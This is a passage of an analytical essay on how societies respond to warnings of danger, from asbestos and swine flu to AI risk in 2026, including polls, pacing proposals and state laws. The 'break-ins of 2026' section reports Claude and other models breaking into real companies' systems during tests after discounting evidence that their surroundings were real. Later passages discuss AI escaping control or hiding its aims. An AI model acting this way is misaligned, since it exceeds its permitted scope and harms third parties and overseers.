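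The result is embarrassing for the critics, who had listed ozone depletion, PCBs, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke as imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some companies complain of over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent precaution where it is warranted.

Much of that scarcity comes from the definition. A small 1998 study led many British parents to refuse the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, because they feared it caused autism. Large studies found no link, but the case doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, doesn't count either, because its American maker, not a regulator, withdrew it in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits. Pregnant women still lost a useful drug, and later evidence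 indicated that it had not caused birth defects.

The second condition excludes even more cases, because proving that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its class of "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A harmless chemical will therefore usually stay among the undecided cases. If all 32 undecided alarms and all 11 unregulated ones were baseless, a broader definition would raise the count from 4 to 47, about twelve times as many and more than half the list. The true count is unlikely to be that high, since some of the 11 were real hazards, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

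No count from this list measures the share of all warnings that are false, because critics of regulation supplied the list. A low count also doesn't show that more precaution would have few downsides. Hansen and Tickner point out that American and European agencies face courts, cost-benefit tests and slow procedures before they can act. Agencies that act only on strong evidence will produce few false positives, but they would probably produce more if they acted on weaker evidence.

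### The four that survived

Saccharin is the clearest of the four false positives. It caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning label on foods that contained it. Scientists later found that the rats developed cancer through a mechanism that doesn't appear to matter in people. Nobody could have known that in 1977, and a label is a mild precaution.

Irradiating food kills bacteria and insects. The FDA allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Further approvals stopped for years, although a WHO review in 1981 found irradiated food safe at ordinary doses. One estimate put the savings from treating a tenth of American poultry at up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think little was lost by not irradiating food, because better hygiene could achieve much the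 same.

Southern corn leaf blight hardly belongs on the list. The fungus destroyed a large part of the American maize crop in 1970, and the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more in 1971 in case it returned. It returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. The danger was still real when the planting decisions were made that spring. If disasters each have a 20% chance of happening, about four in five precautions against them will look unnecessary afterwards, even though all of them may have been sensible.

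The same is true of swine flu, the only one of the four in which the precaution killed people. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. One of them died after a forced march. New strains often appeared at the end of one winter and spread widely the next, and experts believed that every new strain so far had caused a major epidemic. They also thought epidemics came every eleven years, though counting from 1968, the next was due in 1979.

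In March, a committee of advisers favoured vaccinating the whole population. One member proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The full meeting never properly discussed the idea. According to some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached patients before massive outbreaks began. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate 200 million people and later explained, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

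A rough calculation supports the decision to spend $135 million on vaccination. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the cost of a similar pandemic, the spending was worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above about 7%.

No pandemic came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, and six deaths. One in 100,000–200,000 vaccinated people developed the syndrome, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At that rate, vaccinating everybody would have caused 1,000–2,000 cases and perhaps 50–110 deaths, far fewer deaths than a pandemic like that of 1968 would have caused. Lawsuits and compensation roughly doubled the programme's cost.

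The decision to make the vaccine is therefore easier to defend than the decision to start vaccinating people. By the autumn, a small British trial and a study in monkeys had suggested that the virus was mild, and it had not reappeared anywhere. Each month that it stayed away strengthened the case for storing the vaccine instead of using it immediately, because officials could still use the stockpile later but could not undo an injection.

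### Thirty-one warnings a generation later

Hansen and Tickner started with cases that somebody had already called false. A fairer test would start with warnings whose outcome nobody yet knew. Mazur came close to that by using cases from Edward Lawless, who had led a study of American public alarms about technology. Lawless's team found more than 200 alarms since the Second World War and picked 45 for close study. They meant the 45 to be representative, but followed no strict rule in choosing them. They left out most workplace hazards.

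Lawless published the cases in 1977, when many of the disputes were still unresolved. Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings from 1948–1971 with about 30 more years of evidence. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of Mazur's book of the same name, reports that 18 proved true and 13 false. If the 31 were a random sample, the share of all such warnings that prove true could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

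Mazur also found that true warnings usually looked different from false ones from the start. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the press was not already full of other health threats. Those that journalists or campaigners had hyped were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage.

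These signs improve the odds of judging a warning correctly but don't guarantee it. Rachel Carson, a writer outside any research institution, warned of the damage from DDT and other pesticides in *Silent Spring* in 1962, when the public was already worried about other poisons. Her warning was still right about much of the harm to wildlife.

The source of a warning is also a poor guide to whether the people dismissing it have good evidence. In 1951, American dental and medical associations endorsed adding fluoride to drinking water before the government had finished a ten-year trial. Mazur thinks this was reckless, because the safety evidence consisted of little more than crude comparisons between towns. Many opponents were right-wing activists, and researchers said they had an "anti-scientific attitude". The case for safety was much stronger by the 1990s, but the people who dismissed the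 critics in 1951 could not have known that it would be.

Mazur's verdicts are also open to dispute. He counted the cranberry scare as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner classed it as undecided. They also examined mercury in fish, an alleged false alarm they took from his book, and judged the risk real. Disagreement among careful reviewers over several of the 31 cases could easily move the 58% figure by ten points.

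The larger gap in Mazur's set is that it leaves out warnings that never reached the news. Lucy Deane's remarks on asbestos dust would not have qualified in 1898. A reviewer of Mazur's book in *Choice*, a magazine for librarians, noted that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that went unheeded and unhyped but later proved true.

### Technologies that people held back

A defender of the will-to-survive argument can look for evidence in technologies that people chose not to build or use. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. These criteria exclude people who held back to save their own lives, so the collection is better evidence about conscience and regulation than about the wish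 to survive.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Nuclear power could have saved some countries billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines sooner.

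About a dozen more, from airships to human genetic engineering, are only "plausible" cases that nobody has checked.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can restrain even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. The group's main doubt is whether any company gave up very much, since the benefits of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public.

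These cases disprove the claim that nobody ever holds back a profitable technology. But holding back is not the same as taking adequate precautions, and AI Impacts thinks that all three cases may have led to deaths or cost a great deal of money. AI Impacts also disagrees with Hansen and Tickner about nuclear power. It reports that safety rules and public opposition made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Responding to similar complaints, Hansen and Tickner say that American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, largely because of high costs and weak demand. The same slump can therefore be attributed to excessive fear, justified fear or ordinary business decisions.

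Matthijs Maas, then a researcher at Cambridge University, compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people underestimate how often such restraint happens, because weapons that nobody built are easier to forget than those that exist. Most of the thirty-odd countries that began or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up.

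Their reasons varied, though. Some of Maas's cases involve treaties or fear of the consequences, but in others the cause was cost or bureaucratic infighting. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. A reader objected, more plausibly, that the batteries were too weak. The 160 cases show that restraint is possible, but they can't show how often fear of death produces it until someone checks the reasons for each one.

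### What drops out of the record

Each of these collections is missing certain cases, and the omissions don't all favour the same side.

Successes that drew little attention are the easiest to overlook. Nitrites prevent a deadly form of food poisoning in cured meat, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American regulators ordered bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year almost all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the harmful chemicals. Few people remember this, and the American Council on Science and Health includes nitrites in its list of unfounded scares.

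A heeded warning can be counted as a false alarm, as may have happened with the Y2K bug. Omitting or misclassifying successes makes societies look more careless than they are.

False alarms are also forgotten. Victorian doctors warned that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and hardly anyone mentions this now except to mock it. If many foolish warnings have been forgotten like this, the ones we remember make past warnings look sounder than they were, which makes ignoring a new one look less reasonable than it is.

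Some people who dismiss the danger from AI make the opposite mistake. In a public debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun recalled old fears about printing and trains. These technologies all turned out to be safe enough to keep, so the list could not have included a fear that proved right. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived some test. A fuller list of once-new technologies would include asbestos, which proved deadly.

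Survivorship bias is at its worst with extinction. Suppose a hundred worlds each face an even chance of destroying themselves. Historians in the fifty or so that survive will find no extinctions in their records. If the chance were only 1%, historians in the 99 or so survivors would find none either. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from their own survival, but the absence of past extinctions can't by itself show that people are good at preventing them. Near misses, such as the false missile alarm that Petrov handled in 1983, are better evidence because people survive to record them.

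This problem doesn't apply to asbestos or flu, which leave plenty of witnesses. But AI Impacts points out that the danger from most past technologies grew with how much of them people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. A success rate from ordinary hazards might therefore not apply to AI.

### From two hundred alarms to a rate

None of these collections can show what share of real dangers people met with adequate precaution, which is the rate the will-to-survive argument depends on. About thirty missed warnings would be consistent with ten heeded ones, a success rate of 25%, or with 270 heeded ones, a success rate of 90%. Combining the European cases with Mazur's or Maas's would not help, because each researcher used a different rule for what to include.

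A representative sample would have to start with the warnings, for example every health warning in certain journals, official reports and newspapers in a given decade, whether or not anyone took notice. Researchers would need to define a credible warning in advance and allow enough time for slow harms to appear, which for asbestos means 40 years. They would then need to judge separately whether the danger was real and whether people did enough, given what they knew at the time. Where a danger faded after people acted, a comparison with places that did nothing could help show whether the action was the reason. The same sample could test Schubert's suspicion that forecasts lean pessimistic, if researchers kept predictions separate from warnings.

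This would be a lot of work, but feasible. Researchers would need roughly 100 real dangers to estimate the success rate to within about ten percentage points. If 58% of warnings are true, as in Mazur's set, that means about 165 warnings, and Lawless's team started with more than 200. Someone could also start with Mazur's 18 true warnings and ask how well people responded to each. But with a sample that small, if half of the responses were adequate, the true rate could still be anywhere between about 30% and 70%.

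## Artificial intelligence in 2026: what people fear and what is being done

Nobody knows yet whether the warning about advanced AI is true, so a sample of past warnings would have to leave it out. But people are already responding to it. Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry about AI as a threat to human survival, and the head of a leading AI company has proposed laws to slow his own industry. If the will-to-survive argument is right, worry on this scale should be leading people to take precautions.

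### What Americans tell pollsters

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Quinnipiac phones randomly generated numbers and reached 1,397 adults for an earlier AI poll in March. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, trusts this method much more than online polls that anyone can join.

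The wording makes it easy to say yes, because "could potentially threaten" describes only a possibility and people who are "somewhat concerned" may hardly ever think about it. YouGov asked about a stronger claim, that a technology will cause the end of the human race, and found 41% concerned and 45% not concerned. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since YouGov's question covered any technology, but the 73% probably shows how many Americans think the danger is worth worrying about, not how many expect it to happen.

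Between 24 and 28 September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

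Americans also say they would accept slower progress in return for safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for what companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

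But few voters treat AI as a priority. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to prioritise AI.

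These voters may still care about AI. Each could name only two issues, and people who can't pay the rent may reasonably put that first. They also have little reason to vote on AI if they can't tell which party would make them safer. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. But politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and in mid-2026 AI was seldom one of them.

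People who want to slow AI down also fear different dangers. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI systems doing so on their own. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Theusch might support the same slowdown as somebody who fears extinction, but a law that protected drivers' jobs could satisfy him and do nothing about extinction.

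Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. Gallup found that more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). An international agreement would therefore need support from governments whose voters are less worried than Americans.

### Signs of precaution

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. These people earn their living from AI and know it well, so their request is better evidence of real concern than a poll answer. But signing required little sacrifice, since they asked for tools that governments might use later and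 could keep their jobs in the meantime.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covered Amodei's sequel at the end of November. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to:

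- assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally;
- submit models to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders;
- give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have;
- wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one;
- accept that the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

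Anthropic has already delayed its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, by postponing pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei writes that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. A reader of the post adds that the company has also moved a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

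A defender of the will-to-survive argument can cite this delay as good evidence. No law required it, and Amodei says that no incident prompted it, whereas the makers of leaded petrol suspended sales only after workers had died.

Three states have also passed laws on the most advanced AI, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe:

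| State law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

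This is quick by historical standards. California's law took effect less than three years after the scientists' statement of May 2023, whereas Britain's first asbestos rules came 33 years after Lucy Deane's report. However, the duties in the table are mostly about information. They should help outsiders see a danger, but they leave open who would stop a company that reported one. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company at that threshold takes in about every 18 hours.

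### How much time the precautions buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose 75% estimate Gan used in his racing model, calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

Six weeks can shrink to a few days because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the January run can use whatever they find. A waiting period works differently. It keeps each new model out of the research that would produce the next, so the delays add up from one model to another:

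| Waiting period before a new model helps with AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment, if it continued throughout) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The second row also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will do some good even if dangerous AI arrives almost as early as it otherwise would.

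Whether a few months would be enough depends on how hard the problem is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the negotiations fail. A law like the one Amodei proposes might be an adequate precaution if he is right about the difficulty, but if Lifland is right, it would fall far short even if every company obeyed it.

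Meanwhile the companies are still racing. Anthropic plans to start its training run in January. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Proposals to regulate the companies have powerful opponents. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. David Sacks, who advises him on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. This is a reasonable worry about any rule that requires expensive audits, though New York's revenue threshold shows how a law can spare small companies. Amodei notes that the White House has nonetheless set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its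 Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to embedding outside evaluators in companies.

In private, Anthropic has asked for less regulation than its essays might suggest. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that catastrophe was imminent, and that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a provision the company promised to rewrite.

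Spending is much further from what economists recommend. Even 1% of GDP, a small fraction of Jones's baseline, would be about $290 billion a year for the United States. Any total for safety spending depends on what counts as safety, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, but the gap is too wide for the definition to matter much. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, according to *Fortune*. Spending all of it on safety would cover only about a sixth of the $290 billion. A defender could answer that nobody knows how much safety the money would buy.

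### Why people build what they fear

Several people who founded or run AI companies have said publicly that the technology could be lethal. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. They would be among the victims, so their conduct directly tests whether the wish to live produces caution.

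In an essay on their If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider why such people keep building AI. The cynical answer is that they expect someone else to build it anyway. An engineer who thinks that resigning would barely change the odds may as well take the salary and the prestige. Musk has said he dragged his feet on AI because he didn't want to make *The Terminator* real, then decided that it was happening with or without him: "I'd rather be a participant." Yudkowsky and Soares think this is part of the reason, but a smaller part than people claim.

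They put more weight on habit. Engineers usually design a bridge so that the chance of a serious structural failure within 50 years is below 1 in 100,000. Amodei's lower figure of 10% is 10,000 times as high, yet AI researchers trade such estimates so often in casual conversation that the numbers no longer shock anyone. Optimism makes this worse. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge but sees at most a 20% chance of running into trouble. That estimate may reflect the contractor's confidence more than the actual risk.

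Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many of these people don't feel what they say. Someone can accept an argument that everyone may die without picturing the deaths of their own friends and children. They use the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" for the absence of grief or horror in remarks about the end of the world. On this account, the wish to live is as strong as ever, but an abstract belief doesn't trigger it.

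A few people in the field don't accept the argument's first premise. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Such views seem rare, but as when Thomas Austin released his rabbits, the people most comfortable with a risk are the most likely to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand, and that those who thought the problem might be as hard as launching rockets did not start OpenAI.

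All of this is informed guesswork by two people who strongly oppose the companies, and they label much of it as a guess. They cannot observe what an executive feels. Anthropic's delay is at least some evidence that its leaders' fears affect their decisions. The historical cases are firmer evidence. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his own engines exploded, so an inventor can have every reason to be careful and still not be careful enough.

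The developers' own reasons are more coherent than this account suggests. Amodei began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and came to think AI would find them fastest. He thinks the risk from AI isn't fixed, because it depends on how people build it. Anthropic's founders hoped to lower the risk across the whole industry by developing safety methods that rivals would copy. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it.

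If he is right, the wish to live could be a reason to build AI. Suppose rivals will build it whatever Anthropic does, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and Anthropic can cut the chance to 18% by joining them. A person who cared only about survival would join. If Anthropic's entry also made everyone hurry and raised the chance to 22%, the same person would stay out. Amodei acknowledges that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody can measure a difference of a few points, and the people making the estimate stand to grow very rich if they decide to build. Every company can also reason this way, and if they all do, each will be right that the others will go ahead.

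The medical benefits complicate matters further, because an older person who wants to live could rationally accept a much higher risk than a younger one. Suppose each counts only their own years, not those of children, grandchildren or anyone else. A 75-year-old might expect to live 10 more years, or 20 if AI transforms medicine. They gain from going ahead as long as the chance that AI kills everyone soon is below 50%, since half of 20 is 10. A 25-year-old who expects 55 more years, or 65 with the same advances, breaks even at a risk of about 15%.

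In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. DuPont made a similar promise about CFCs and kept it 13 years later, but AI companies may not have that long to be persuaded.

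### Whether a disaster would change minds

Many people who expect society to cope with AI are relying on a warning shot, a disaster that prompts society to act. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022) argues that a major disaster plainly caused by an AI laboratory would bring severe restrictions. In its scenario, a large technology company releases a system that people install in household devices, power networks and weapons, and copies of it deliberately kill large numbers of people. Grieving families blame the company, politicians compete to condemn it, and Congress sets up a regulator like the one for medicines. Readers accepted that the public reacts differently to man-made and natural disasters. For example, Americans made nuclear power very hard to build but did much less to prepare for pandemics.

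The nuclear example is weaker than it looks because, by Hansen and Tickner's figures, American utilities had deferred most of their planned reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Thalidomide would have been a better example, since visible harm from a known maker's product led Congress to pass a stricter drug law within a year.

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that nobody knows what a warning shot would do, and that it might even speed up AI. He was more confident that it would not turn a civilisation that was "massively failing" at the problem into one that handled it well. If a warning shot did make the difference, he expected that the world would already have been close to success. lc agreed, so they differ less than the post's title suggests. lc predicts that governments would impose curbs, but neither expects the curbs to solve the problem.

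Other readers doubted that the cause would be clear. One imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI that broke into the controls and others blaming human hackers, terrorists or poor security. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that AI was to blame, but the disaster is no longer news. Another reader expected a large disaster to bring strong rules but thought that small disasters were more likely and easier to ignore. A third argued that the real pressure had been against military uses of nuclear technology, which mostly escaped regulation. By analogy, a government might respond to an AI disaster by banning the public from buying AI chips while the laboratories carried on.

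Covid provides evidence for both sides. Pessimists argued in 2022 that governments had failed an easier test, because a pandemic had killed millions and the world had still not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though hardly anyone profits from them. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the riskiest of these experiments until new rules were ready. Optimists can point to the lockdowns and the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a lockdown would be to switch off the largest data centres, which a frightened government could order in a day. That would work only if the dangerous system still depended on those data centres and no copies were running elsewhere.

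### The break-ins of 2026

Last summer, between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to the Indian Express (2026).

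In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and carrying on with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. People can read this as a mistake by the testers, who should have checked the connection, or as a fault in the models, which should have stopped. A testing mistake calls for better test procedures, but a fault in the models suggests that a more capable model might do far worse.

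Much happened in the following weeks, including the September call for a slowdown and the White House's hotline with China. The incidents may have helped bring these about, but the dates don't prove it. The employees published their letter two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, and Illinois had signed its law in July. Amodei says Anthropic's training delay was not a response to any incident. At the end of November, he was still proposing an outline for federal legislation.

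Polls give mixed evidence. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did, so the break-ins had no visible effect on the answers. But the question was about daily life, which a break-in at someone else's company hardly affects. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern, though it differs by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

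These incidents met some of lc's conditions, since people had built the systems and the companies admitted responsibility. But nobody died, so they can't show how the public would respond to a disaster with thousands of victims. They fit lc's prediction less well than the prediction that small incidents change little. They may have mattered more to specialists, who learned something new from them about how models behave, and information was what influenced the players in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiments.

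### Scoring AI on speed and legibility

The dangers from AI deserve different scores. When a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, the damage appears within days and the hospital knows it is a victim. That threat is fast and fairly legible, which may be why more Americans fear people misusing AI than AI acting alone.

The threat that AI systems will escape human control and kill people is much less legible. Nobody has died from it so far. The possible victims include everybody, so no group has the special reason to organise that the asbestos workers' unions had. People could dispute the cause even after an accident, as the break-ins showed. Nobody knows how long the harm would take to appear either, because a system that hid its aims might do harm on its first day or after years of useful work.

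Experts disagree most about the size of the threat. Yann LeCun compares fears of AI to old fears about trains, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Some of the people warning about AI also profit from it, which is unusual for a contested threat. The makers of leaded petrol and asbestos denied or hid the harm, whereas Amodei and his critics at the AI Futures Project agree that AI could be catastrophic and argue about how much delay would make it safe. That should make it easier for the public to believe in the danger, although Sacks's charge of regulatory capture shows that a company's warning can also arouse suspicion.

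They disagree about speed too. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Richards and colleagues expected a much slower process, with checkpoints while machines took over industry. Both could be right, since software can improve in months while factories take years to build. But the checkpoints protect people only if a system needs its own factories before it can do serious harm, and a system that could design a virus or take over weapons might not need them.

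On present evidence, loss of control is therefore a contested threat and probably a fast one, like the 2008 financial crisis, although the public has had much more warning this time. A serious accident with an obvious cause could very quickly make the threat easy to recognize. But if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, Congress may have only one or two sessions to act before then.
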